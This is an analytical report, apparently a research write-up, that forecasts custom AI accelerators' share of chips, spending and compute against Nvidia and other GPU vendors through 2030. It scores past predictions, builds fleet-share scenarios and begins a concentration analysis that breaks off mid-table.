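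The agreements support a much lower estimate. If 3 gigawatts bring in $35 to 42 billion in 2027, AMD earns $12 to 14 billion per gigawatt, so $134 billion would require about 10 gigawatts in 2030 alone. All three agreements together will have about that much left after 2027. Spread evenly over 2028 to 2030, that is about 3.5 gigawatts a year, which would bring in $42 to 49 billion in 2030, or just over 3 percent of the market. AMD needs large new orders to reach its target, and most of the capacity already announced isn't known to be binding.

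AMD's share of computing power has been somewhat higher than its share of spending (about 5 percent against 3.5 percent in 2025), so a reasonable range for AMD is 4 to 12 percent of the compute shipped in 2030. Huawei and Cambricon could add 2 to 4 percent. They had about 4 percent of the fleet at the end of 2025, but to keep that share they would have to grow as fast as the rest of the market despite limited access to advanced manufacturing and memory. Cerebras, Intel, Qualcomm and others might add up to 1 percent. These vendors are unlikely to all do well at once, so merchant vendors other than Nvidia will probably supply 6 to 15 percent of the compute shipped in 2030. The central estimate is about 10 percent.

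## Weighing past predictions that custom chips would displace Nvidia

Predictions that custom chips would take Nvidia's AI business began in May 2016, when Google revealed the TPU. Nvidia's data-center revenue grew from $143 million a quarter then to $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026. This growth is weaker evidence against the forecasts for 2030 than it seems, because many of the old predictions had no date or number, some concerned a different market, and several people who expected Nvidia to keep its position were also partly wrong.

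### The first TPU

In 2016, Google executive Urs Hölzle said GPUs were "already going away a little" because they were too general for machine learning, according to ETCentric's *Google Develops its Own Chip to Speed Up Machine Learning*. Google was then using more than 1,000 TPUs. *Google's AI Chip Could Be a Threat to NVIDIA*, a Fox Business investment column, argued that Nvidia had a serious problem if TPUs really did ten times as much work per watt. It compared AI to bitcoin mining, where GPUs had replaced ordinary processors and custom chips had then replaced GPUs.

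The comparison to Bitcoin mining turned out to be poor because mining repeats one fixed calculation, while AI workloads kept changing and Nvidia redesigned its GPUs for them. Deloitte's *Hitting the accelerator* describes Nvidia's Volta generation as reportedly 12 times better at training than its predecessor. Google also kept buying GPUs. In November 2026, its cloud division was one of five cloud providers receiving Nvidia's new Vera Rubin racks, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

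Jensen Huang dismissed the threat from Google's TPUs in 2016. CIO's *Nvidia chief downplays challenge from Google’s AI chip* reports that he said TPUs were only for inference, that GPUs were much better at training, and that many companies would never build their own chips. The claim about inference was out of date by 2017, when Google introduced a second-generation TPU that could also train models. The claim about customers has held up well. Nvidia's sales to AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises rose 195 percent in the year to October 2026, to $47.5 billion a quarter. The same accounts imply that its sales to hyperscalers, which do design chips, rose only about 70 percent, to $60.1 billion. Custom chips may explain part of the difference, but hyperscalers also rent GPUs from the AI clouds.

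Feldman (2016), writing for the supercomputing site TOP500, was more cautious. He thought TPUs wouldn't upend the market for standard processors, "at least not yet", but that the largest companies might eventually bypass chipmakers as they had bypassed server makers. This prediction has held up best, but it gave no date, so it was hard to prove wrong. A year later, TOP500's *Google Reveals Technical Specs and Business Rationale for TPU Processor* described TPUs as no threat to Nvidia and Intel's FPGAs as the bigger danger in inference. Nvidia's business did keep growing, but TPUs became a much larger rival than FPGAs.

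### The first predictions with numbers

Deloitte predicted in late 2017 that FPGAs and ASICs would make up more than 25 percent of data-center machine-learning chips by the end of 2018. It stated clearly that it was counting chips, not money. It expected more than 500,000 GPUs, 200,000 FPGAs and 100,000 ASICs, which would put ASICs alone at about 12 percent. No one published final counts, but the prediction was probably right, since Microsoft already had "hundreds of thousands" of FPGAs in use when Deloitte made it. The prediction gave very little information about Nvidia's future.

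Tractica's *Deep Learning Chipset Market to Reach $66.3 Billion by 2025* (2018) forecast that ASIC revenue would exceed GPU revenue by 2025. More than three-quarters of the projected market was in phones, cars, cameras and other devices, so the forecast could have come true even if data centers used no custom chips.

The clearest long-range prediction is in McKinsey's *Artificial-intelligence hardware*, from December 2018. GPUs then did almost all data-center training, and McKinsey expected ASICs and GPUs to each do about half by 2025. It didn't specify whether it meant half of the chips, spending or computing power. In 2025, custom chips made up about 26 percent of the computing power sold and roughly 10 percent of spending, for training and inference together. No one has published a split for training alone, but those totals make it implausible that custom chips reached half of training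 by either measure.

McKinsey's forecast for inference was further off. It predicted that in 2025 ordinary processors would have 50 percent of the market and ASICs 40 percent, leaving 10 percent for GPUs and everything else. DIGITIMES later reported that Nvidia alone has 74 percent of inference, but didn't state the unit. McKinsey's analysts didn't foresee large language models, which GPUs could already run but which are far too demanding for ordinary processors.

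### Inferentia and the start-ups

Amazon launched cloud servers with its Inferentia chip in 2019 and promised up to 40 percent lower cost per inference than Nvidia's G4 servers, according to ZDNet's *AWS announces EC2 instance based on custom-built Inferentia chip*. EE Times' *Hyper-scale Infrastructure Services Accelerate* (2020) reported that Nvidia had 86 percent of the accelerator instance types (the kinds of server that customers can rent) at major clouds in March 2020.

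Liftr Insights' *Nvidia Investors May Not See This Competition Brewing* (2021) then reported that Amazon's Inferentia configurations had increased by more than 170 percent in about a year. A configuration is an entry in a cloud company's catalog, and it might represent ten chips or a hundred thousand. Liftr Insights also didn't give Inferentia's starting share. If Inferentia had started at 1 percent of all configurations, growth of 170 percent would have taken it to 2.7 percent at most. Amazon eventually reached 6 percent of the world's AI computing power, but mainly with Trainium2, a later chip.

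Graphcore, a British start-up founded in 2016, based its business on the same idea as the TPU. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Graphcore*, by an investor at the firm, argued that specialized chips would outperform GPUs because GPUs were not designed for machine learning. Graphcore's co-founder Nigel Toon recalled in an interview with Turing Post that Nvidia was still small then and "we thought we could compete with them". In 2022 Graphcore had sales of $2.7 million and a pre-tax loss of $205 million, and SoftBank bought it in 2024 (Morningstar's *Bristol-based AI chipmaker Graphcore bought by SoftBank*).

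Graphcore's chip beat Nvidia's on some workloads, according to xpu.pub, but the design didn't suit the ever-larger models customers wanted to run. Jon Peddie Research's *SoftBank buys Graphcore* also attributes the company's difficulties to low manufacturing yield, immature software and slow progress with cloud companies.

In April 2024, Groq's chief executive, Jonathan Ross, said he expected to deploy 1.5 million of Groq's LPUs by the end of 2025 (Longport, 2024). He compared that number with the 500,000 H100s that Nvidia had deployed in 2023 and concluded that Groq might have half of the world's inference compute. He treated very different chips as comparable and ignored everything Nvidia would sell in the meantime. Even if every LPU had matched an H100, 1.5 million of them would have provided only 7 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

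By September 2025, supplying over half of inference compute had become Groq's "mission", with no target date, according to a post shared by Ross (2025). Later that year, Groq licensed its technology to Nvidia for about $20 billion, and Ross joined Nvidia (Prometheus Root's *Jonathan Ross*).

### Recent predictions

Omdia has made two such predictions. In *NVIDIA Maintains Position in 2020 Market for AI Processors*, Oliver (2021) reported that Omdia estimated Nvidia's share of data-center AI processor revenue at 80.6 percent in 2020 and expected rivals to gain significant share in the coming years. Epoch AI put Nvidia's share of spending at 79 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The two estimates cover slightly different chips, but they show no sign that Nvidia lost much share.

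Omdia analyst Alexander Harrowell said in 2024 that custom chips, especially TPUs, were starting to take share from GPUs, according to UKTIN's *Omdia*. He gave no figure, but he was right if share is measured by computing power. Google's share of the combined computing power of its chips and Nvidia's rose from 15 percent in 2023 to 24 percent in 2025.

At about the same time, some observers still considered custom chips unimportant. One writer in Semiconductor Engineering admitted to having seen them as a niche at the start of 2025, when Google and Amazon already had about 20 percent of installed computing power. Within months the writer changed position and estimated that spending in 2030 would be $100 to 130 billion on custom chips and $200 to 270 billion on GPUs, which would give custom chips about a third of the total.

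TrendForce stated in October 2025 that ASIC shipments would surpass GPU shipments in 2026. Less than three months later, TrendForce (2026) forecast that custom chips would account for 27.8 percent of AI servers that year and GPUs for 69.7 percent. It expected custom servers to lead only in growth rate. The October statement was probably about growth too. In December, DIGITIMES predicted that ASIC shipments would grow faster than GPU shipments. Taken literally, the October statement looks wrong whether one counts servers or chips, since GPUs have a small majority for 2026 even in DIGITIMES's latest chip count.

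On March 19, TrendForce described Meta as "aggressively advancing" its next custom chips. Three weeks later, it reported that those chips were late, slightly lowered its 27.8 percent estimate for custom chips, and put the GPU share above 70 percent. If other servers' share stayed at 2.5 percent, the new estimate for custom chips was below 27.5 percent. The change is small because Google's program is much larger than Meta's. In July, TrendForce reported that Meta had trimmed its volumes but was speeding up again. The final figure for 2026 isn't available yet.

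| Prediction | Deadline | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, 2017: FPGAs and ASICs over 25% | End of 2018 | Chips | Probably correct |
| Tractica, 2018: ASICs ahead of GPUs | 2025 | Revenue, mostly outside data centers | Can't be scored for data centers |
| McKinsey, 2018: ASICs do half of training | 2025 | Not stated | 26% of compute, about 10% of spending, for all workloads |
| Omdia, 2021: rivals gain significant share | "Coming years" | Revenue | Nvidia at 81% in 2020 and 79% in late 2025 |
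| Groq, 2024: half of inference compute | End of 2025 | Chips, treated as compute | Far too high |
| Omdia, 2024: custom chips starting to gain | None | Not stated | Correct for compute |
| TrendForce, 2025: ASICs pass GPUs | 2026 | Not stated | About 46% of chips and 27% of servers in current forecasts |
| TrendForce, January 2026: 27.8% custom | 2026 | Servers | Slightly too high as of April |

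### Three reasons for error

Delays in custom chip programs explain much of the error in McKinsey's forecast. For custom chips to handle half of all training by 2025, several companies would have needed competitive training chips, and for most of that time only Google had them. Amazon's first large volumes came with Trainium2, Meta's chips were mostly slow, and TrendForce still called Microsoft's program experimental in August 2026. The Meta episode also shows that outsiders can be late to learn of a delay, even when they follow the supply chain every two weeks.

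Other predictions look worse than they were because the market grew so much. According to Omdia, Nvidia's rivals sold about $0.8 billion of AI processors in 2020. By 2025 they were selling roughly $39 billion a year, about fifty times as much. Anyone who had predicted this growth in 2021 would have expected it to hurt Nvidia, but Nvidia's sales grew almost as fast. TechInsights' *Five Key Trends for Compute in 2025* reports that TSMC's revenue from AI accelerators tripled in 2024.

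Nvidia can also grow while it loses share. It sold about 2.7 times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, even as it lost share to Google. In a market that grows 2.5-fold in a year, a company could fall from 66 percent of sales to 26 percent without selling less. Nvidia's record revenue therefore doesn't refute a prediction that it would lose share.

A market share prediction that doesn't specify a measure can be judged either right or wrong. In 2024 Google bought 2.19 million TPUs, while Nvidia earned about $102 billion in compute revenue from roughly 3.7 million GPUs. Of the two companies' total, TPUs made up 37 percent of the chips, 18 percent of the computing power and 7 percent of the spending. A prediction that TPUs would take "a third of the market" would have been roughly right by chip count but much too high by spending. Predictions for years before 2022 are even harder to check,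 because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* doesn't go back that far.

### Whether the record discredits the 2030 forecasts

People have been predicting a shift to custom chips for ten years, but Nvidia still supplies most of the world's AI computing power. A sceptic can reasonably say that today's forecasters have the same incentives and blind spots as earlier ones.

However, the failures of start-ups like Graphcore and Groq are good evidence about new merchant vendors but weak evidence about hyperscalers. These start-ups sold to outside buyers, who could always choose Nvidia instead, while Google can use TPUs in its own products even if no one else wants them.

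The new forecasts also start from a much higher base. McKinsey expected custom chips' share of training to rise from almost nothing to half in seven years. By DIGITIMES's figures, custom chips already make up 46 percent of the chips shipped in 2026, and the unit forecasts for 2030 range from 55 to 68 percent. That rise would multiply the ratio of custom to merchant chips by about 1.4 to 2.5. In the spending forecasts, the custom share rises from 17 percent today to between 30 and 50 percent in 2030, which would multiply the ratio of custom to merchant spending by two to five. Past disappointments are therefore a stronger argument against the spending forecasts than against the unit forecasts.

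There is also much more evidence of demand for custom chips than in 2016. By the end of 2025 Google held more AI compute than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, mainly because of its TPUs (Epoch AI). Apple has disclosed that it trained models on TPUs (The Fab, *The ASIC Inflection*), and Anthropic has signed five-year leases on TPU systems. None of the predictions made before 2022 had large outside customers or multi-year contracts behind them.

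Other risks have hardly changed. Meta's and MediaTek's delays show that chips still arrive late. Moving software between chips has become easier, but getting the best performance still takes specialists. Nvidia still releases new generations quickly, and its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, so it clearly plans to sell many more GPUs. A new kind of AI model could also suit GPUs better than the custom chips now being designed, as happened after 2018.

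The most recent errors, unlike earlier ones, have mostly been underestimates of how quickly custom chips would gain share. In August 2025, Dell'Oro expected custom chips to reach half of shipments by 2029, and newer forecasts put that in 2027. The record is therefore a reason to widen the range around the 2030 forecasts, not simply to lower them.

### A rule for widening a range

McKinsey's prediction gives a rough idea of how much wider. It implied one unit of custom compute for each unit of merchant compute, and the actual ratio in 2025 was 0.35, an error of a factor of 2.8 over seven years. That is about 1.16 per year. Rounding up to 1.2, because one case is so little evidence, gives a simple rule. Let *r* be the forecast ratio of custom to merchant chips and *n* the number of years until the target date. The range is then

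*r* ÷ 1.2ⁿ to *r* × 1.2ⁿ.

For 2030, *n* is 4 and the factor is about 2.1. The middle of the unit forecasts is about 62 percent, or 1.6 custom chips per merchant chip. Dividing and multiplying that ratio by the factor gives a range of 0.78 to 3.3, or 44 to 77 percent. The spending estimate is 30 to 50 percent, and applying the same rule to its middle, about 40 percent, gives 24 to 58 percent. The factor represents an error of ordinary size, so the true share should fall outside these ranges perhaps one time in three.

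The rule passes a check against newer forecasts. It would have given a range of 33 to 67 percent around Dell'Oro's forecast of a 50 percent share for custom chips in 2029. If custom chips reach 59 percent in 2027, as DIGITIMES expects, and their ratio to GPUs then grows by TrendForce's 15 percent a year, their share will be 65 percent in 2029, just inside the range.

Widening the range doesn't help when the measure is unclear. The rule gives 24 to 32 percent around TrendForce's 27.8 percent for 2026, which easily covers the April revision but not the 41 to 46 percent that other forecasters get by counting chips. If a forecast has no stated measure, a forecaster should calculate the share under each plausible measure and keep the results separate.

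Only the low end of a forecast should be adjusted for possible delays. If the forecast depends on a chip that hasn't shipped in volume, such as OpenAI's second-generation chip for 2028, the forecaster should recalculate it with that chip a year late and use the result as the low end if it is lower than the rule's. Binding orders might justify a smaller factor for the years they cover, but there were too few of them behind any past prediction to estimate how much smaller.

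## Calculating the 2030 fleet from yearly shipments

Most published forecasts cover a single year's shipments, but the fleet at the end of 2030 will contain several years' worth. To find custom chips' share of it, a forecaster adds up what each year's chips still contribute:

custom share of the fleet = Σ (*N* × *p* × *f*) for custom chips ÷ Σ (*N* × *p* × *f*) for all chips

The symbol Σ means adding the results for every year up to 2030. For each year's chips:

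- *N* is the number shipped.
- *p* is the average computing power per chip in H100e. It depends on how many of the year's chips belong to the newest generation.
- *f* is the fraction in service at the end of 2030. Retirements lower it for old chips, and the wait for installation lowers it for the newest ones.

Published forecasts give *N* for a few years at most. The forecaster has to supply *p* and *f*, and *p* affects the result more than anything else in the formula.

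### Why growth decides the lag

Epoch AI finds 2.5-fold yearly growth since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At the 2.5-fold rate, each year's additions are 40 percent of the next year's, so chips less than a year old make up 1 − 1/2.5 = 60 percent of all the computing power ever sold. Chips between one and two years old make up 40 percent of that share, or 24 percent of the total.

Suppose custom chips' share of new computing power rises by five percentage points a year, from 30 percent in 2026 to 50 percent in 2030. Their share of the whole 2030 fleet is then the average of the yearly shares, weighted by the fraction of the fleet's computing power that shipped in each year.

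| Year sold | Custom share of new compute | Part of fleet, 2.5-fold growth | Contribution | Part of fleet, 1.3-fold growth | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 60.0% | 30.0 | 31.6% | 15.8 |
| 2029 | 45% | 24.0% | 10.8 | 24.3% | 10.9 |
| 2028 | 40% | 9.6% | 3.8 | 18.7% | 7.5 |
| 2027 | 35% | 3.8% | 1.3 | 14.4% | 5.0 |
| 2026 | 30% | 1.5% | 0.5 | 11.1% | 3.3 |
| Earlier | 24% | 1.0% | 0.2 | not counted | |
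| Fleet | | | 47% | | 43% |

With fast growth, custom chips' share of the fleet is three percentage points below their 50 percent share of new chips. With slow growth, the gap is seven points, because older chips, a smaller share of which are custom, still make up much of the fleet.

The slower case leaves out chips from before 2026 because additions grew much faster than 1.3-fold in those years. Extending the 1.3-fold rate backward would overstate how many old chips are in the fleet. The actual stock at the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100e, 24 percent of it custom. If suppliers add about 35 million H100e in 2026, including that stock lowers the custom share of the 2030 fleet from 43 to 41 percent.

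### Converting the 2027 chip counts into compute

DIGITIMES forecasts 26 million accelerators for 2027, 59 percent of them custom. Converting that forecast into computing power requires the speed of each main type of chip.

Nvidia rates a Rubin GPU at 17.5 quadrillion dense 8-bit operations per second, or 8.8 H100e. The specification also lists 50 quadrillion, but that figure is for 4-bit arithmetic and assumes the chip can skip zeros.

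Google's training chip, the TPU 8t, is worth about 3.2 H100e if it runs half as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 4-bit ones. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) write in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* that the 4-bit format doubles the speed of the chip's matrix units, which supports this assumption. A Rubin is 2.8 times as fast as the TPU 8t. Tom's Hardware puts the ratio of raw compute per socket at roughly 3 to 1.

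The inference chip, the TPU 8i, is harder to rate because sources disagree about which number format its published speed refers to. Gupta and Mugazambi list 10.1 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* gives 11.6 quintillion 8-bit operations per second for a group of 1,152 chips, which is also 10.1 quadrillion each. If the 8i runs equally fast in both formats, as Ironwood does, it equals 5.1 H100e. If it runs half as fast with 8-bit numbers, it equals 2.6. The higher figure is more likely, because Gupta and Mugazambi mention that 4-bit numbers double the speed only for the 8t. With that figure, an even split between the 8t and 8i averages 4.1 H100e per chip, which is lowered to 4.0 to allow for some remaining Ironwoods.

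Amazon's Trainium3 performs 2.52 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, according to AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025). *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture* confirms that this is the dense rate. A Trainium3 is therefore equivalent to 1.3 H100e, about twice a Trainium2. The conversion uses 1.3 H100e for every custom chip except Google's. This is probably too low for OpenAI's chips and too high for many of Meta's.

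Nvidia will still be selling Blackwell GPUs alongside Rubin in 2027, and the mix can be estimated from the previous change of generation. Blackwell first shipped in late 2024, and Epoch AI's quarterly estimates imply that it made up 75 percent of Nvidia's units in the first nine months of 2025, excluding the H20 made for China. If Rubin reaches the same share in 2027, Nvidia's average GPU will be worth about 7.25 H100e. For other GPUs, the conversion assumes that AMD ships 880,000 MI455Xs and that the rest match a GB300, which gives an average of 6.75 H100e.

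Prices for Rubin, TPU v8 and Trainium3 are not public, so the spending column uses prices for the previous generation: $12,000 for a TPU, $4,000 for other custom chips, $43,000 for an Nvidia GPU and $27,500 for other GPUs.

| 2027 | Chips | Share of chips | H100e per chip | H100e | Share of H100e | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 8.01 million | 31% | 4.0 | 32 million | 27% | 17% |
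| Other custom chips | 7.25 million | 28% | 1.3 | 9 million | 8% | 5% |
| Nvidia | 9.10 million | 35% | 7.25 | 66 million | 56% | 70% |
| Other GPUs | 1.59 million | 6% | 6.75 | 11 million | 9% | 8% |
| All custom chips | 15.26 million | 59% | 2.7 | 41 million | 35% | 22% |

Custom chips make up 59 percent of the units but 35 percent of the computing power. Total spending is $560 billion, 22 percent of it on custom chips, which is close to Bernstein's estimate of 20 percent of about $500 billion. If Rubin sold for $60,000, custom chips' share of spending would fall to 19 percent, but their share of computing power would not change.

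The total of 118 million H100e looks high. Two more years of 2.5-fold growth from 2025 would give only 86 million, and AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projected 60 million. DIGITIMES's forecast combines a 64.5 percent rise in the number of chips with a new Nvidia generation 3.5 times as fast as the last, and a shortage of parts could slow either one. If Rubin made up only half of Nvidia's units, the total would fall to 104 million and the custom share would rise to 40 percent.

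Unit counts can also mislead within Google's own range. Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security* reports that the TPU 8i Max puts two chips on one package, and Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists it with twice the compute of the 8i. A forecaster who counts packages rather than chips would have half as many units, each worth about 10 H100e, which is more than a Rubin.

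### How Nvidia can lose units and gain compute

Converted in the same way, DIGITIMES's figures for 2026 total 35 million H100e, about what 2.5-fold growth from 2025 would give. Nvidia supplies 62 percent of that total and custom chips 32 percent. The calculation assumes that Rubin makes up 5 percent of Nvidia's units, as Blackwell did in 2024. It counts each TPU as 2.5 H100e, as Epoch AI's third-quarter figures imply. It also assumes that other custom chips match Trainium2's speed and other GPUs match the GB300's.

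Nvidia's share of units would fall from 49 percent in 2026 to 35 percent in 2027, but its share of computing power would fall only from 62 to 56 percent. A smaller loss of units could leave it with more of the compute than before. Suppose Google ships 6 million TPUs in 2027 instead of 8 million, and Nvidia fills the gap with the same mix of GPUs:

| | 2026 | 2027, if Google falls short |
|---|---|---|
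| Nvidia's share of chips | 49% | 43% |
| Nvidia's share of H100e | 62% | 65% |
| Custom share of chips | 46% | 51% |
| Custom share of H100e | 32% | 27% |

In this case the number of Nvidia chips per 100 other chips falls by 22 percent, but the speed of Nvidia's average chip relative to the others rises by 41 percent, which more than offsets the drop. In DIGITIMES's own forecast, the number of Nvidia chips per 100 others falls by 43 percent, which is too much for Rubin's higher speed to offset.

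The same thing has already happened in Google's favor. Epoch AI estimates that in the first quarter of 2024, TPUs made up 42 percent of the chips that Google and Nvidia together added, and 18 percent of the computing power. A year later, TPUs' share of the chips had fallen to 33 percent, but their share of the computing power had risen to 21 percent because Google had moved to the much faster v6e.

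### How fast shipments can keep growing

Computing power grows as chips improve and as more of them are made. AI 2027 assumes that chips improve 1.35-fold a year and production grows 1.65-fold, so computing power grows about 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI gets a similar result from spending. The largest cloud companies have raised capital spending by about 70 percent a year, and a dollar has bought about 30 percent more computing power each year, which together also give growth of about 2.2-fold a year.

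Spending can't rise at that rate for long. Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. After that, the companies have to fund further growth from borrowing, savings or new investors.

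JPMorgan expects cloud capital spending to grow by only 9 percent in 2028, as 李 reports. If a dollar still buys 30 percent more computing power each year, the computing power shipped would grow about 1.4-fold that year. Forecasts for the whole accelerator market imply somewhat faster growth. Spending would have to rise 18 to 36 percent a year to get from $560 billion in 2027 to SemiAnalysis's $923 billion or AMD's $1.4 trillion in 2030, and the computing power shipped would then grow 1.5- to 1.8-fold a year.

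Growth of 1.6x per year after 2027 is a reasonable middle value. At that rate, yearly shipments would grow from 118 million H100e in 2027 to 484 million in 2030. Chips sold from 2026 through 2030 would total 1.13 billion H100e, about 55 times everything sold by the end of 2025.

### How long a chip stays in service

Accelerators fail gradually, and large operators plan for it. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes how optical switches at Google drop a failed TPU from its group and bring in a spare, so that training can resume from its last saved state. Wear on a chip roughly doubles with every 10 to 15 degree Celsius rise in temperature, so identical chips could have very different lifespans in different data centers.

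Many owners will replace chips that still work, because electricity is scarce. An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the data center's other power use, so 100 megawatts can run about 71,000 of them. Nvidia says the same power can run 40,000 Rubins, which supply 354,000 H100e. An owner who can't get more electricity could therefore get about five times the computing power by replacing every H100 on the site with Rubins.

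High demand, by contrast, keeps old chips in use longer. Epoch AI reports that hourly GPU rental prices were about 30 percent higher in the spring of 2026 than at the start of the year. At those prices, an old chip can earn more than it costs to run, so an owner with spare electricity has no reason to scrap it. Epoch AI calls the exact lifespan of chips controversial and thinks many from 2023 or earlier are still running.

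The scenarios below assume that chips last about five years, so the fleet at the end of 2030 includes every chip sold from 2026 onward and none sold earlier. Real retirements would be more gradual, but growth in shipments makes the difference small. Even if no chips were retired, those sold before 2026 would make up less than 2 percent of the fleet.

### Three scenarios for 2030

All three scenarios start from the 2026 estimate and use the same total computing power for each year. They also assume that the relative speeds and prices of custom and merchant chips stay at their 2027 levels.

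**The custom share stalls.** Google ships 6 million TPUs in 2027, Nvidia fills the gap, and custom chips stay at 51 percent of units. This could happen if Anthropic doesn't turn its plans for 2028 and later into orders, or if the second-generation chips from OpenAI and MediaTek arrive late.

The calculation uses DIGITIMES's forecast that custom chips will make up 59 percent of units in 2027. It then raises their share by one percentage point a year, the pace JPMorgan forecasts for 2028, to reach 62 percent in 2030, the middle of the published range.

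**Custom chips' share keeps climbing.** After 2027, the ratio of custom to merchant chips grows by 25 percent a year, the same growth rate that Bloomberg Intelligence's revenue forecasts imply for the ratio of spending. Custom chips reach 74 percent of units. Broadcom would have to deliver most of the gigawatts it expects to supply in 2028, and then find an equal amount of new demand.

| Custom share | Stalls | Follows the forecasts | Keeps climbing |
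|---|---|---|---|
| Chips shipped in 2030 | 51% | 62% | 74% |
| Spending in 2030 | 16% | 25% | 36% |
| H100e shipped in 2030 | 27% | 38% | 51% |
| H100e in the fleet, end of 2030 | 27% | 37% | 46% |
| Custom H100e in the fleet | 300 million | 420 million | 520 million |

In every scenario, custom chips make up most of the units but less than half of the fleet's computing power. In the first scenario, their share of new compute is about the same as in 2025, when it was 26 percent, so custom programs would have grown only as fast as Nvidia over those five years.

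In the spending row, the middle scenario's 25 percent agrees with older estimates from AMD and TechInsights. But Broadcom's outlook pointed to 30 to 50 percent of spending in 2030, which fits only the last scenario or a higher one. Both sets of forecasts could be right if custom chips become larger and more expensive, as Google plans with its ninth-generation TPU.

The 2027 conversion also assumes that Nvidia sells a much faster GPU for the same price, so a dollar spent on custom chips buys only 1.9 times as much peak compute as a dollar spent on merchant chips, compared with 3.3 times for TPUs at 2025 prices. If custom chips received half of all spending, they would provide 65 percent of new compute at the 2027 ratio, compared with 77 percent at the 2025 ratio. If Nvidia charges more for Rubin, the 2027 ratio will be higher than 1.9.

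### Which assumptions matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time and recalculates the custom share of the 2030 fleet.

| Assumption | Change tested | Follows the forecasts (37%) | Keeps climbing (46%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per chip | Custom chips 1.8 times slower or faster relative to merchant chips from 2027 | 25–51% | 32–60% |
| Google's volume | 38% fewer TPUs from 2027, or 50% more from 2028 | 30–44% | 38–53% |
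| Growth | 1.3-fold or 2.5-fold a year after 2027 | 37–38% | 44–48% |
| Retirement age | Three years, or no retirements | 37–38% | 45–47% |
| Installation delay | Two quarters, or none | 37% | 44–46% |

**Computing power per chip** has the largest effect. A factor of 1.8 has precedent, since the average TPU gained that much on the average Nvidia GPU between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates. Disagreement about a single specification can matter too. If the TPU 8i is worth 2.6 H100e instead of 5.1, the middle scenario's fleet share falls from 37 to 32 percent. The input most worth checking is the speed of the chips due in 2028 and 2029, since those two years and 2030 make up 86 percent of the fleet.

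**Google's volume** comes next, and published forecasts of it differ widely. Peddie forecasts 5 million TPUs in 2027 and 7 million in 2028. Rallies' *DRAM Demand to Surge 27%, TPU Shipments May Exceed 35M Units* reports a forecast of more than 35 million by 2028, which may be a running total and has little support elsewhere. The low case in the table uses Peddie's figure for 2027 and assumes nobody replaces the missing TPUs. If Nvidia replaced them all, the middle scenario would end at 25 percent instead of 30.

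Electricity provides a separate check on Google's TPU volume. An Ironwood draws up to 960 watts, or about 1.9 kilowatts with overheads, and Gupta and Mugazambi put the new TPUs at up to twice its performance per watt, so a gigawatt can power about 2.4 million H100e of the new chips. The 5 gigawatts that Broadcom expects to supply to Anthropic in 2027 would power 12 million H100e, or 3 million TPUs. If Anthropic takes at least half of Broadcom's TPUs that year, Broadcom will ship no more than about 6 million. This supports a total below DIGITIMES's 8 million, unless MediaTek also delivers a large number of TPUs.

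Errors in the chip counts for the other custom programs matter less because those chips are slower. Epoch AI cut its Trainium2 estimate from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million, according to its *Changelog*. A cut that large to the 2027 count of all non-Google custom chips would lower the custom share of that year's computing power by only about two percentage points.

**Growth** in shipments affects the fleet share only if the custom share changes from year to year. In the middle scenario, the custom share of shipments stays between 35 and 38 percent from 2027 on, so the fleet share hardly depends on how much each year contributes. In the last scenario, the custom share is highest in recent years, so faster growth raises the fleet share by giving those years more weight.

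**Retirement age** matters little if both kinds of chip last equally long, but they might not. A company that owns both its chips and its data centers may keep TPUs running for years after a cloud provider with limited power has replaced its GPUs. If merchant chips lasted three years and custom chips five, custom chips would make up 41 percent of the fleet in the middle scenario. With the lifespans reversed, they would make up 34 percent.

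**Installation delay** changes the size of the fleet much more than its composition. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, and 12 million if it took two. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, needed about three months for installation in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes a lag of several months after the vendor's sale. A two-quarter delay in 2030 would cut the running fleet by about a quarter in every scenario, from 1.13 billion H100e to 860 million.

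The share would change noticeably only if one kind of chip waited longer than the other to enter service. If Broadcom's customers lacked data centers and custom chips waited two quarters while GPUs went straight into service, custom chips' share of the fleet in the middle scenario would drop from 37 to 31 percent.

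## Judging whether custom chips concentrate compute among their owners

Custom chips can make one part of the AI industry less concentrated and another more so. Google's TPUs have reduced Nvidia's share of chip design, but they have also made Google the world's largest owner of AI compute. The answer therefore depends on whether one counts the companies that design, own, use or manufacture the chips.

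### Chip designers

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which squares each company's percentage share of a market and adds up the results:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten companies of equal size score 1,000. US antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

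The table applies the index to designers' shares of the world's AI computing power. The 2030 figures use the scenario that follows the published forecasts, with custom chips at 37 percent of the fleet. They are based on the assumption that Google keeps its 2027 share of custom computing power and Nvidia keeps its 2027 share of merchant computing power. The smaller designers' shares are rough guesses.

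| Designer | Share, end of 2025 | Squared | Share, end of 2030 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 66% | 4,356 | 54% | 2,916 |
| Google | 18% | 324 | 29% | 841 |
| AMD | 6% | 36 | 6% | 36 |
| Amazon | 6% | 36 | 4% | 16 |
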